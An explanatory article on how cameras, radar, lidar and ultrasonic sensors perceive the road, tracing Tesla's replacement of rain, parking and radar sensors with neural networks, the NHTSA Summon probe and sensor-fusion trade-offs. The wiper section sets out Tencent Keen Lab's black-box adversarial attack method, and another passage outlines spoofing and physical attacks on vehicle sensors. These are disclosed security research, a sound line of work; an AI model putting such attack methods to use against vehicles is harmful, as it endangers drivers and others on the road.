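# Camera and radar perception in self-driving cars: what goes wrong when learned systems replace simpler sensors

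## What each sensor measures and what a learned camera system infers

Perception is the part of a driving system that uses sensor data to work out which objects are near the car, how far away they are and how fast they are moving. Cars had sensors for parts of this job long before anyone tried to make them drive themselves. An optical rain sensor behind the windscreen starts the wipers, ultrasonic sensors in the bumpers trigger a beep when a wall is close, and a forward radar lets cruise control keep its distance from the car ahead. Each of these single-purpose sensors serves one function and measures one physical quantity, or a few in the case of radar.

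Since about 2016 some carmakers, Tesla most of all, have given these jobs to cameras and a neural network, a program that learns from training examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. This approach is called learned perception. One set of cameras can serve the wipers, the parking display, cruise control and steering. Cameras are also much cheaper than lidars, or laser scanners. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) gives a price of $20 to $50 for a camera in volume production, compared with $500 to $5,000 for a lidar. But a camera records only light, so software has to infer distance, speed and rain from the picture.

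### Echoes of sound, radio and laser light

Miller's essay on rival robotaxi designs, *Seeing Like a Sedan*, distinguishes active sensors, which emit a signal and measure what comes back, from passive ones such as cameras, which depend on light already in the scene. The optical rain sensor is a small active sensor that shines infrared light into the windscreen at an angle where dry glass reflects nearly all of it back. A raindrop on the outside lets some of that light escape.

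An ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse of sound too high-pitched for people to hear, typically at 40 to 50 kHz, and times the echo. *SoundFence* (2021) gives the distance as the speed of sound multiplied by the delay and divided by two, since the sound travels out and back. A wall 2 m away returns an echo after about 12 milliseconds. The method works without identifying the obstacle, but only at short range. Bosch specifies a minimum distance of 15 cm for its sixth-generation sensors and a maximum of 2.5 to 5.5 m, depending on the version. AUMOVIO's *Ultrasonic sensor* page gives a range of 10 cm to 6 m.

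Inside that range the errors are modest and well understood. Sound travels about 5 percent slower at −10 °C than at 20 °C, enough to misplace the wall by about 10 cm if the software ignores the difference. A thermometer only partly corrects this, according to *A deep learning approach for direction of arrival estimation* (2022), because air temperature varies around the car and along the sound's path. An echo also lasts a while, so the designer has to choose which moment counts as its arrival. Ultrasonic sensors cannot detect painted parking bays, which return no distinct echo. *FisheyeMultiNet* (2019), which describes a camera-based parking system, therefore treats ultrasonics as useful only for parking between two objects. Ultrasonic sensing is also beginning to use learned systems, and Bosch now advertises AI that classifies the height of an obstacle from ultrasonic data.

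Car radar emits radio waves, commonly at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 3.9 mm. Most of these radars transmit chirps, short bursts whose frequency rises at a steady rate S. Nissov and Alexis (2026), in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation*, set out the arithmetic. An echo from distance d returns after a time 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. The radar mixes the two signals and reads off the difference, the beat frequency f_b, which gives

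d = f_b · c / 2S.

With a chirp that climbs 10 MHz every microsecond, an object 100 m away produces a beat of about 6.7 MHz.

A radar measures speed using the Doppler effect, the change in frequency when source and reflector approach each other. For an echo the shift is 2v/λ, where v is the closing speed and λ the wavelength. At 77 GHz, a closing speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) shifts the echo by about 15 kHz. This is tiny compared with the beat frequency, so the radar extracts it by comparing successive chirps. If the chirps are 20 microseconds apart, the object comes 0.6 mm closer between them, the round trip shortens by 1.2 mm, and the echo's phase changes by nearly a third of a cycle. A radar can therefore measure speed from a burst of chirps lasting a few thousandths of a second, without assuming anything about the object's size or type.

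Radar can measure speed unambiguously only up to a limit. If the echo's phase shifts by more than half a cycle between chirps, the reading wraps round to a false value. In *RadarOSV* (2026), a car with a relative speed of −18.6 m/s appeared at +1.7 m/s on a radar with many transmit antennas, which give finer angular resolution but lower that limit. *RadarOSV* took its speeds from a second, simpler radar instead. Doppler also measures only motion along the beam, which *DRO* (2025) calls radial velocity, so a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the beam shows almost no speed.

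Radar's serious weakness is separating objects that lie at similar angles. The finest angle it can separate depends on the wavelength and the width of the antenna array, and a car has little room for a wide array. *Performance Analysis of Automotive SAR With Radar Based Motion Estimation* (2022) gives about 1° for the best car radars of the time and describes that as insufficient for automated driving. At 100 m, 1° spans 1.7 m, nearly the width of a car. In an experiment in *Self-Supervised Learning for Enhancing Angular Resolution in Automotive MIMO Radars* (2023), two pedestrians walked side by side about 1 m apart. With a 44-channel array, their echoes began to merge beyond roughly 15 m, and past 25 m the radar could not separate them. Radio waves also reach the radar indirectly after bouncing off guard rails and tunnel walls, which puts ghost objects in the data. *Automotive Radar Performance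 in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) notes that other cars' radars can raise false alarms or hide real targets.

Conventional car radars have their antennas in a horizontal row and so cannot measure height, as *RadarXFormer* (2026) points out. This matters most for stationary objects. From a moving car, a bridge, a manhole cover and a stopped lorry ahead all appear to approach at about the car's own speed, so a radar that cannot measure height has little information to distinguish them. According to *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021), radar detects stationary objects well, but the software often discards those detections, especially if the object has never been seen moving, because otherwise the car would brake for bridges. The paper cites data from the driver-assistance company comma.ai on ten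 emergency brakings in which the human driver had not intervened. Overhead structures triggered two of them, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more.

Carmakers state the consequence in their manuals. Volvo's *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control* warns that above about 30 km/h, if the car ahead moves aside and reveals a stationary one, the system will ignore the stationary car and accelerate to the stored speed. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions* carries a similar warning. Something similar happened in Culver City, California, in January 2018. A Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's steering and speed assistance, was following another vehicle when that vehicle changed lanes and exposed a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated from 21 to 31 mph, issued a warning half a second before impact and never applied its emergency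 brakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident brief, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, named the driver's inattention and an Autopilot design that permitted it as probable causes. The technical failure cannot be attributed to radar alone, since this car braked only when radar and camera agreed, but the board noted that stationary vehicles were hard for every manufacturer's system.

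Newer "4D" radars measure height as well as range, speed and horizontal angle. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* that the radar returns are still sparse. Radar is especially useful in bad weather. Scholtes and Eckstein report that fog and dust have little or no effect on it, though intense rain shortens its range.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of infrared laser pulses, and builds a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. It distinguishes angles far more finely than radar and is accurate to centimetres at ranges beyond 100 m. But fog, dust and rain scatter its light, as they do the light that reaches a camera.

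### Distance and speed from an image

A camera maps the world onto a flat grid of pixels. A point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z lands at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the focal length in pixels. The image preserves only the ratios X/Z and Y/Z, so an object twice as large and twice as far away produces the same image. In IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*, Leaf Jiang, whose company NODAR sells a rival method based on widely spaced cameras, gave the example of an adult at 50 m and a child at 25 m.

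To recover distance, the software needs one more fact, such as the object's real width W. If the object spans w pixels, then

Z = fW / w.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide spans 18 pixels at 100 m. If the software measures 17 pixels, it places the car at 106 m, and if it measures 19, at 95 m. A one-pixel error shifts the estimate by 5 to 6 m at 100 m but by only about 20 cm at 20 m, because the error grows with the square of the distance. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021) gives the error as Z²n/(fW), where Z is the distance, n the error in pixels, f the focal length in pixels and W the car's width.

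The assumed width can also be wrong. If the software assumes that a 2 m wide vehicle is 1.8 m wide, it will estimate the distance as 90 m when it is actually 100 m. Software can avoid assuming a width by calculating distance from the camera's height and the point in the image where the tyres meet the road, but this requires a flat road and a level car. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) reports that 2° of pitch can cause errors above 10 percent at ordinary following distances.

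Speed is harder still to infer, because it is calculated from the difference between two uncertain distances. Suppose the car in the example closes from 100 m to 70 m in one second, so its true closing speed is 30 m/s. If the two measurements err by one pixel in opposite directions, the calculated speed could be as low as 22 m/s or as high as 38 m/s. The calculated time left before collision is then between 1.8 and 3.3 seconds, instead of 2.3. Between consecutive video frames, the car moves only about a metre, which is much less than the distance error.

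Using more frames improves the distance estimate, since random pixel errors tend to average out over a longer sequence. The system can also calculate the time to collision from how fast an object's image grows, without knowing the object's width, though pixel errors still affect the result. But waiting for more frames delays the estimate. Miller recounts how the engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove camera-guided Mercedes sedans on European motorways in the 1990s, and how they failed when another car cut in sharply, because the system needed several frames to judge its distance.

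A second camera lets the system triangulate distance. The baseline B, the spacing between the cameras, replaces the width W in the error formula. With cameras 1.2 m apart and the same focal length, a one-pixel mismatch at 100 m causes an error of about 8 m, more than for a car of known width. But the designer knows the baseline exactly, and it stays the same whether the object is a car, a child or a fallen ladder. Kilian Weinberger, a computer-vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla's forward cameras were too close together for triangulation and that the company probably relied on training.

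In training, engineers show the network many images with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. The answers may come from people who label objects by hand or from another sensor that measured the distance when the image was taken. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described training on more than 1.5 petabytes of video with radar data and human labels. A network trained this way can combine size, perspective, shading, road contact and motion, and it can recognise a van and use a van's typical width. Its distance estimates are much more accurate than the one-line formula suggests, but how dependable they are depends on how closely the scene matches the training data. Weinberger objected that some situations are unique and nobody can train for them.

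But the camera resolves angles more finely than radar. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel near the centre of the image covers about 0.06°, which is about seventeen times finer than a radar with 1° resolution. The camera also captures colour and paint, so it can pick up lane markings, traffic lights and the brake lights of the car ahead.

### From image to braking decision

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, divides a driving system into perception, planning and control. A network takes an image and returns a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Systems with several cameras combine features from all the images and project them onto a map of the ground around the car. Tracking software then links detections from frame to frame, so that a series of boxes becomes one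 object with a position and a velocity. The planner predicts where that object will go and compares its path with the car's own. If the time to collision falls too low, the controller brakes.

*Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a small working system that combines radar with a camera check that uses no neural network. The system accepts a radar track only after the object has appeared in three updates in a row, which removes most ghost detections. The camera then checks the corresponding part of the image for an obstacle, and the system calculates the time to collision and operates the brakes. Waiting for three updates delays braking. At 15 updates a second, the wait is a fifth of a second, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 m.

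A perception system can report something that is not there (a false detection) or fail to report something that is (a missed detection). The designer trades one error against the other by setting a threshold, the confidence score below which the system ignores a detection. Suppose a network gives a drifting plastic bag a score of 0.60 for "pedestrian" and a man in a dark coat at night a score of 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the car brakes for both, and with 0.7, it brakes for neither. No threshold makes it brake for the man but not the bag, which would take a better network or better data. Radar signal processing also uses thresholds, and Wu and colleagues note that it usually drops weak echoes before any later software can use them.

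A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour, so one false detection per 100,000 frames would mean about one an hour. Tracking objects across frames removes many of these errors if they are brief and random. But an error caused by something in the scene, such as a shadow that resembles an obstacle, may last as long as the shadow is in view.

How much error is tolerable depends on whether a human is supervising the car. Engineers rank automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot is level 2, and so is the consumer version of its "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), despite the name. Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision researcher at ETH Zurich, told IEEE Spectrum that an automatic braking system that backs up a human can be allowed to miss the occasional pedestrian,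 whereas a system in full control has a margin of error of fractions of a percent. The designer of a driver-assistance system can therefore set a high threshold for braking to reduce false braking, and rely on the driver to brake for pedestrians the system misses. The same threshold is more dangerous in a driverless car because nobody is there to correct those misses.

Attackers cause some errors deliberately. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer, often through a change that a person would hardly notice or would think harmless. A physical attack alters what is in front of the sensor, for example with a sticker on a sign or a projected image, so the attacker needs no access to the car's computers. Spoofing means sending a sensor a false signal that it processes as a real echo or object. Older sensors can also be spoofed. *SoundFence*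 observes that ultrasonic sensors accept the first echo to arrive without checking it. Khan and colleagues found 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025, most of them aimed at a single sensor.

Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings, either by merging the raw data or by comparing each sensor's detections. Pollefeys argues for fusion on the grounds that three different sensors will hardly ever make the same mistake at once. This is true only if the sensors fail independently. Fog impairs cameras and lidar together, which is an example of a common-cause failure, where a single event disables supposedly separate systems.

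### Which sensors carmakers have replaced

Tesla removed sensors one at a time. According to Tesla Info's *Tesla Deep Rain*, the company fitted a rain sensor until it launched its own Autopilot hardware in late 2016, before its camera-controlled wipers were ready. The NTSB, which investigated the Culver City crash, dates that hardware to October 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that September that Tesla would make radar Autopilot's primary sensor. Less than five years later, Tesla dropped radar because, it said, cameras alone now did better, as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops Radar; Is Autopilot System Safe?* (2021) reported. Electrek (2022) then reported Tesla's announcement that it would remove ultrasonic sensors too. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* lists the parking functions that new cars lacked at first, and Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics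 for its vision sensing approach* gives the number removed as twelve per car.

Other carmakers have moved in both directions. Volvo first made lidar standard on its EX90, then made it optional, and then withdrew it, according to Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch LiDAR for 2026* (2025). Volvo attributed the withdrawal to supply-chain risk after a break with its supplier Luminar, according to EV Powered's *Volvo drops LiDAR tech from all-electric EX90 and ES90 for 2026*, so the decision is weak evidence that cameras had made lidar unnecessary. Rivian announced lidar at an event covered in Grzelewski's *Rivian CEO says the EV maker's new large driving model* (2025). The R2 is due to carry it, according to EVdances' *Rivian's Next Step Toward Scalable Autonomy*.

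| Date | Maker and models | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Tesla, all new cars | Rain sensor dropped; camera-controlled wipers came later | Tesla Info, NTSB |
| May 2021 | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Forward radar dropped for cameras | IEEE Spectrum |
| 2022 | Tesla Model S and Model X | Forward radar dropped for cameras | Thubron |
| October 2022 | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Ultrasonic sensors dropped for cameras | Electrek |
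| 2023, as announced | Tesla Model S and Model X | Ultrasonic sensors dropped for cameras | Fierce Sensors |
| 2026 model year | Volvo EX90 and ES90, Polestar 3 | Luminar lidar dropped | Electrek |
| Announced December 2025 | Rivian R2 | Lidar added | Grzelewski, EVdances |

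## Cameras in place of rain sensors and parking sensors

Controlling the wipers is one of the easiest tasks a carmaker can give a neural network. The software has to decide whether the glass is wet and how fast the blades should move, but it doesn't have to estimate the distance or speed of other objects. An optical rain sensor measures only reflected infrared light and starts the wipers when the light falls below a set level. Tesla released its camera-based replacement about a year after it stopped fitting that sensor.

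### A wetness score

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes in detail how a Tesla Model S used a camera instead of a rain sensor to control its wipers. The lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, reverse-engineered a 2018 version of the car's software. A fisheye camera with a 120-degree view photographed the scene through the windscreen. A neural network used only for this task gave each image a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the glass was wet. Ordinary code then combined the score with the driver's sensitivity setting and other conditions, and sent a speed command to the wipers.

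The score can respond to anything in the picture, including things far beyond the windshield. Tesla chose its cameras to find lanes and vehicles, and in Levin's *Why Are Tesla’s Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?* (2024), Chris Fox, an engineer at the consultancy Munro & Associates, guessed that a camera set up for the road might not pick up raindrops reliably.

The Tencent team tried to build an adversarial example that would start the wipers on dry glass. They had full access to their own car's Autopilot computer, so they could swap in an image just before the network and read the network's score just after. They could not inspect the network itself, parts of which Tesla had compiled into a closed form, so they could only test it by trying inputs. The usual methods for attacking such a black box either estimate how the score responds to small changes in the pixels or train an imitation of the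 network. Both need many trials, and each trial on the car took at least a second.

So the team used particle swarm optimisation, which makes few assumptions about the function being searched. The program started with 50 random noise patterns, added each one to the same photograph of a dry windscreen, and recorded the scores. It then moved each pattern towards a blend of that pattern's best version so far and the best version so far among all 50, and scored them all again. Each trial took a second or more, so one round took at least 50 seconds. The search raised the score from 0.0113 for the original photograph to 0.8204, far above the team's example threshold of 0.25, yet a person could hardly tell the two pictures apart. When the team fed the altered picture to the car with the wipers on automatic, the wipers started moving very fast.

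An attacker outside the car cannot change every pixel the camera records, so the team tried confining the noise to a patch. This lowered the score but kept it above the threshold. The patch's exact shape and brightness were still difficult to reproduce in the real world, so the team put an electronic display in front of the camera and ran the search on the images the camera captured. Scattered black and white pixels hardly raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. Worley noise, a pattern graphics programmers use to imitate stone, water or living cells, raised it much more. The team suspected that the network responded mainly to texture. When a television displayed this pattern, the wipers behaved as if someone had sprinkled water on the windscreen.

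Tencent Keen Security Lab remarked that conventional automatic wipers do not have this problem. It presented this as common knowledge and did not test a conventional sensor, but the optics support it. A conventional sensor measures how much of its own light the windscreen reflects. A picture on a television does not change that amount, so someone would have to put something on the windscreen to fool the sensor.

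Tesla replied, in a statement that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with the study, that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen and that the result was not a safety or security issue. The company added that the automatic setting was still in beta (an unfinished test version) and that customers could always choose the manual one. Tesla was right about the danger, since a few wiper strokes on dry glass hurt nobody. The team had imagined using a roadside screen or an advertising display in a taxi's rear window, but demonstrated only the television. The advice to use the manual setting was of limited help because, according to Levin, Tesla historically required drivers to leave the wipers on automatic if they wanted to use Autopilot.

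### Eight years of updates

Ordinary scenes fooled the network as well. Karpathy told a conference in 2018 that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had reasoned that cameras could detect rain because raindrops are visible. The network at first mistook tunnels and smudges for rain, and Karpathy's team had to label many images as rain or not rain. He told the conference that the feature now "mostly works". Musk apologised for the feature in May 2023 and promised a network that would use several cameras. In January 2024 Levin was still collecting complaints from owners whose wipers ran rapidly in sunshine or barely moved in a downpour. Smudges and street lights were among the suspected causes.

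A month later, Electrek's *Tesla is updating its notoriously bad auto wipers ‘soon’* (2024) reported another promised update. By April Musk had declared the fault fixed, according to Tesla Oracle's *Elon Musk says Tesla auto wiper issues are fixed in FSD v12.3.3* (2024), but some owners kept reporting it. The fan site TeslaMagz reports that by mid-2025 some reviewers rated the wipers about as good as ordinary rain-sensing ones in many situations, though still weak in drizzle and road spray. These accounts don't establish an error rate, because people whose wipers work seldom write about them. Tesla may also simply have put little effort into the problem for long stretches.

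The most interesting repair came in April 2026, when the US patent office published Tesla's application *Wiper Friction Estimation for Autowiper Performance Improvement* (2026). It describes a way to estimate how hard the blade is rubbing on the glass. The software multiplies the voltage and current supplied to the wiper motor to get the electrical power, then subtracts everything that power does apart from overcoming friction at the blade:

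blade friction power = V · I − motor losses − linkage losses − air drag − rate of change of the blade's kinetic and potential energy.

The software makes this calculation only in the middle part of the sweep, which in one version is about two-thirds of the total. There the blade moves fast and at a nearly steady speed, so friction accounts for a larger share of the power. Near the ends, most of the power goes into accelerating the blade. Friction on dry glass can be more than three times that on wet or icy glass. High friction suggests the blade is scraping dry glass, while friction below the normal wet value suggests frost or ice. The software sends the result back to the Autopilot computer, which can use it to confirm the cameras' report of rain or suppress a false one.

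Tesla has brought a physical measurement, blade friction, back into a job it had given to cameras alone. The patent application describes it as a sense of touch. Friction can be measured only while the blade is moving, so the measurement can cut short a false wipe after a stroke or two but cannot reveal rain that the cameras miss while the wipers are parked. Ordinary infrared sensors make mistakes too. According to the application, they confuse rain with snow, ice and dirt, though patent applicants always have a reason to find fault with existing methods.

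On 10 April 2026, Tesla engineer Yun-Ta Tsai said the friction method was running on the whole fleet, as reported in Tesla North's *Tesla “Solves” Auto Wipers* (2026). The article left open whether this included every hardware version. Tesla's online Cybertruck manual, in the chapter *Windshield Wiper and Washers*, still labels the automatic setting a beta.

### Parking without echoes

Parking sensors are harder to replace, because the software has to measure how much room is left within a few centimetres of the bodywork. An ultrasonic sensor in the bumper measures that gap with every pulse, but a camera behind the windscreen cannot see it.

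If a car's camera is 1.4 m above the ground and 2 m behind the front edge of a bonnet 0.7 m high, its lowest line of sight over the bonnet meets the ground 2 m in front of the car. A concrete block 20 cm high drops out of view when it is about 1.4 m from the front of the car. Unless the car has another camera in the front bumper, the software must store the block's position and update it as the car moves forward. This works for stationary objects but fails if a shopping trolley rolls into the strip hidden by the bonnet. After the car has been parked overnight, the software also has no recent images of that strip.

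Ultrasonic sensors also miss some obstacles. Polestar's *Park Assist limitations* warns that chains, thin glossy poles and low obstacles can be in a "signal shadow", so that the warning tone stops just when the driver needs it.

Tesla replaced its ultrasonic sensors with an occupancy network, a neural network that estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. It can represent an obstacle without first identifying it. According to IoT World Today's *Tesla Removes Ultrasonic Sensors From Autopilot* (2022), Tesla was already using an occupancy network in the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), and expected it to have a longer range than the ultrasonic sensors and to distinguish between objects.

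Tesla began dropping ultrasonic sensors in October 2022, before the parking software was ready, so new cars lacked four functions. These were Park Assist, which warns of nearby objects at under 5 mph; Autopark, which steers into a space; Summon, which moves the car forwards or backwards from a phone; and Smart Summon, which brings it to its owner across a car park. Automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping stayed on, according to Electrek's table of affected features. Stopford reports in *Teslas temporarily losing functions with removal of sensors* that Tesla said it would restore the four functions once they reached "performance parity" with existing cars.

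Park Assist came back first, just under six months later by Electrek's count, but it probably did not match the sensor-based version. Not Tesla App's *Tesla has released vision Park Assist with Tesla update 2023.6.9* reported that Tesla would use data from owners to improve the distance estimates, aiming to match the accuracy of sensor-based systems. TechRadar's *Tesla finally rolls out new Autopark feature* reported that Autopark returned in a later update, and Electrek noted that the new version let the driver pick a space on the screen. Tesla also replaced Park Assist's flat obstacle display with a three-dimensional reconstruction of the surroundings, according to *Tesla Autopilot Director Talks About the Future of High Fidelity Park Assist*.

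Tesla's manuals are an imperfect guide to how well cameras work as parking sensors. In the *Park Assist* chapter of the Model 3 manual, Tesla warns that the system may miss objects lower than about 20 cm and cannot alert the driver to a kerb that has moved into a blind spot. So even if the software remembers hidden objects, Tesla does not promise a warning based on that memory. The chapter describes a camera-only system, but its list of objects that may cause problems includes those that absorb sound. The same item appears in the *Park Assist* chapter of an older manual for cars with ultrasonic sensors. Tesla seems to have carried over much of the old list, so it is a poor record of what causes problems for the cameras.

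### The Summon investigation

Smart Summon returned as Actually Smart Summon, and its crashes are the best-documented errors in this section. On 6 January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and can order recalls, opened investigation PE24033, covering an estimated 2,585,000 Teslas. The opening document, *Crash incidents during Actually Smart Summon sessions* (2025), cites one complaint and at least three press reports of cars failing to detect posts or parked vehicles. Some users said they had too little time to react, even though releasing a button in the phone app stops the car.

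NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, after counting 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, with no injuries. In its closing document, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), the agency found that the cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked alongside and short bollards, typically early in a session. It attributed almost all the incidents to the system or the user failing to detect or respond to the surroundings, and noted that the app did not give the user a complete view around the car.

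In two crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras. The software did not detect the blockage and drove into parked cars. Both users could have seen the obstructed image in the app, but neither stopped the car. Blocked or blinded cameras are more serious at road speed. In another incident, the car did not yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and again the user did not intervene.

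Tesla sent out six software updates during the investigation. Two on 15 January 2025 improved the detection of blocked cameras, and two more, on 20 and 30 January, made the software miss fewer blockages caused by snow or condensation. On 6 February Tesla gave the cars a more detailed occupancy network to improve their response to moving gates. The sixth update, on 20 November, added detections from a separate object-detection neural network. This second network may detect a gate arm that the occupancy network misses, but if both depend on the same cameras, snow on the lens would make both fail.

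Electrek's *NHTSA closes Tesla Smart Summon probe after 159 incidents* took the closure to mean that the updates had adequately fixed the problems. But NHTSA said it closed the case because the incidents were infrequent and low in severity, and that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24033-01* (2025) had asked Tesla how much each update was expected to reduce the crash rate and how much it actually did. The closing document gives neither figure.

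Outsiders also cannot calculate the incident rate. NHTSA wrote that a fraction of 1 percent of "millions" of sessions led to an incident. The 159 incidents would be about one in 12,600 sessions if there were two million sessions, and about one in 63,000 if there were ten million. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla had asked the agency to keep the number and duration of sessions confidential permanently, arguing that competitors could profit from them. The incident count is probably too low as well, since an owner who scrapes a bollard may not report it.

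The investigation is also a poor test of whether Tesla should have kept its ultrasonic sensors. It covered cars from 2016 onwards, many of which have the sensors, and the closing document does not separate cars with them from cars without. That comparison would have been useful because ultrasonic sensors are designed to detect obstacles such as a bollard close to the bumper.

### What the savings bought

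Fox estimated that a rain sensor costs $10 at most and perhaps less than a dollar. Torque News cites a Munro Live estimate of about $114 a car for the ultrasonic sensors. Replacing the ultrasonic sensors therefore saved a significant amount on each car, and it also added functions such as outlines of objects on every side. The case for replacing the rain sensor is much weaker, because Tesla saved only a few dollars a car and spent more than eight years trying to match a part that other manufacturers buy off the shelf.

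Tesla could sell both features unfinished because their errors usually do little harm. An unnecessary wipe squeaks and wears the blade a little, and if the wipers don't start in the rain, the driver can notice and switch them on. A false parking alarm makes the driver look round, so the designer can set a low threshold and accept many false alarms. If the alarm misses an obstacle, the car is at least moving slowly. Moderate braking stops a car in about half a metre at 5 mph, but takes 90 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h), where the car also has about 180 times as much energy if it hits something. Needless braking at that speed is also dangerous because the driver behind may not stop in time.

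Even at low speed, a reversing car can kill a small child, and Tesla states in the Model S version of *Park Assist* that the system does not detect children, pedestrians or animals. Wiper errors also matter more when the car is steering itself. Turning on Tesla's self-driving features sets the wipers to automatic, and the forward cameras are behind the same windscreen the driver looks through. If the software fails to detect rain, the images it uses to steer and brake may also get worse.

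Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at Guidehouse Insights, told Levin that the wipers were evidence that Tesla's vision systems are generally poor. He suggested that software which reports raindrops on dry glass might also report an obstacle on an empty road and slam on the brakes. This inference is weak because, in the car that the Tencent team examined, the wipers had their own network, while a much larger one handled lanes and many of the other major tasks. Errors in the wiper network are therefore little evidence of how often the larger one goes wrong. But both networks infer physical facts from images, and Tesla eventually added a measurement for the wipers that could contradict the camera. The forward radar had supplied such a measurement for braking until Tesla began removing it in 2021.

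## Tesla's removal of radar and the false braking reports

In May 2021 Tesla began delivering the Model 3 and Model Y in North America without forward radar. A month earlier, according to Claims Journal, Musk had called radar one of the last "crutches" the company wanted to remove. Within a year NHTSA was investigating complaints that these models slowed sharply on empty roads.

### Karpathy's case against radar

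Karpathy gave the fullest technical defence of removing radar in a June 2021 talk at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. *Watch Tesla Vision Development Explained By Company's AI Guru* (Yoney, 2021) reports that he accepted radar usually measures distance and speed well. But he objected to its false alarms at manhole covers and overpasses.

*Tesla Vision*, one viewer's notes on the talk, is a weak source, but it reports that false slowing at bridges was very common in Tesla's older camera-and-radar system. It also reports that the radar tended to lose track of the car ahead and pick it up again when that car braked very hard. In another of Karpathy's examples, the older system detected a stationary vehicle at 110 m, while the camera-only system began slowing at 180 m. At 30 m/s, a car covers the extra 70 m in 2.3 seconds, and having that distance reduces the braking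 needed to stop in time from 4.1 to 2.5 m/s².

Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* also reports Karpathy's claim that cameras alone had higher precision and recall than cameras and radar together. This would mean that a larger share of the objects the camera-only system reported were real, and that it missed a smaller share of the real objects. He told the audience that the new system was a hundred times better than the radar, which was "starting to contribute noise", according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). It is unclear what the factor of a hundred measured.

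Radar was important in training the camera network that replaced it. Tesla collected a million ten-second videos and labelled six billion objects in them with their distance and speed. Because the labelling software worked on recordings, it could run each video forwards and backwards and use larger networks than a car's computer can handle. Radar data and human reviewers then helped correct the labels. Tesla next ran the new network in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, where it made predictions but controlled nothing. More than 200 triggers picked out situations worth examining, including cases where camera and radar disagreed. Tesla repeated this cycle of testing and retraining seven times. Cars built without radar can't detect such disagreements, so Tesla gave up one way of finding camera errors in its newer cars.

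Outsiders could not check the results. McLellan (2021), in *Tesla Goes All-In on Vision...and Supercomputers*, noted that Karpathy showed the older system confused by a bridge abutment and a parked truck, and was unlikely to show examples where it did better than the new one. The viewer's notes give one crash per 5 million miles for the older system and no rate yet for the new one, which had covered 15 million miles, only 1.7 million of them with Autopilot on. At the older system's rate, one would expect about a third of a crash in 1.7 million miles, so no crashes over that distance would have shown very little about the new system's safety.

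### When two sensors disagree

Musk had put the argument more simply in a tweet on 10 April 2021, quoted in *Tesla All-In For Computer Vision*, when he asked, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He answered that vision was much more precise, so Tesla should improve its cameras instead of its sensor fusion.

There is a sound statistical idea behind this. Suppose a camera and a radar both estimate the distance to the same car, with independent random errors of typical size σ_c and σ_r. The best weighted average has an error σ given by

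σ² = σ_c² · σ_r² / (σ_c² + σ_r²).

If the radar's errors are ten times as large as the camera's, the radar gets a weight of about 1 percent and reduces the combined error by only half a percent. That would hardly justify an extra part and its software. But the assumption about the radar's errors is doubtful for closing speed, which only the radar measures directly. Most of Karpathy's examples concern a different problem, in which the radar has picked up the wrong object or lost the right one.

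Averaging doesn't help when the sensors disagree about whether an object exists. If the radar reports an obstacle under a bridge and the camera reports a clear road, the car must either brake or not. The invented figures below show the designer's difficulty. They assume a good camera, a radar with more false alarms and more missed objects, and independent errors.

| Braking rule | False obstacles per 1,000 hours | Missed obstacles per 100,000 real ones |
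|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 | 100 |
| Radar alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 101 | 1 |
| Brake only if both do | almost 0 | 1,099 |

With either simple rule, adding the radar makes one kind of error much worse. This is the strongest form of Tesla's argument, and it applies best to a driver-assistance system, where frequent false braking annoys customers and the human driver is supposed to catch what the system misses.

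A designer can also go beyond these two rules. Software can give the camera more weight in clear daylight and the radar more weight in fog, or use the camera to identify an object and the radar to measure its speed. A disagreement between the sensors is also useful, because it means at least one of them is wrong. Without the radar, the camera makes the same errors, and the car has one less way to detect them.

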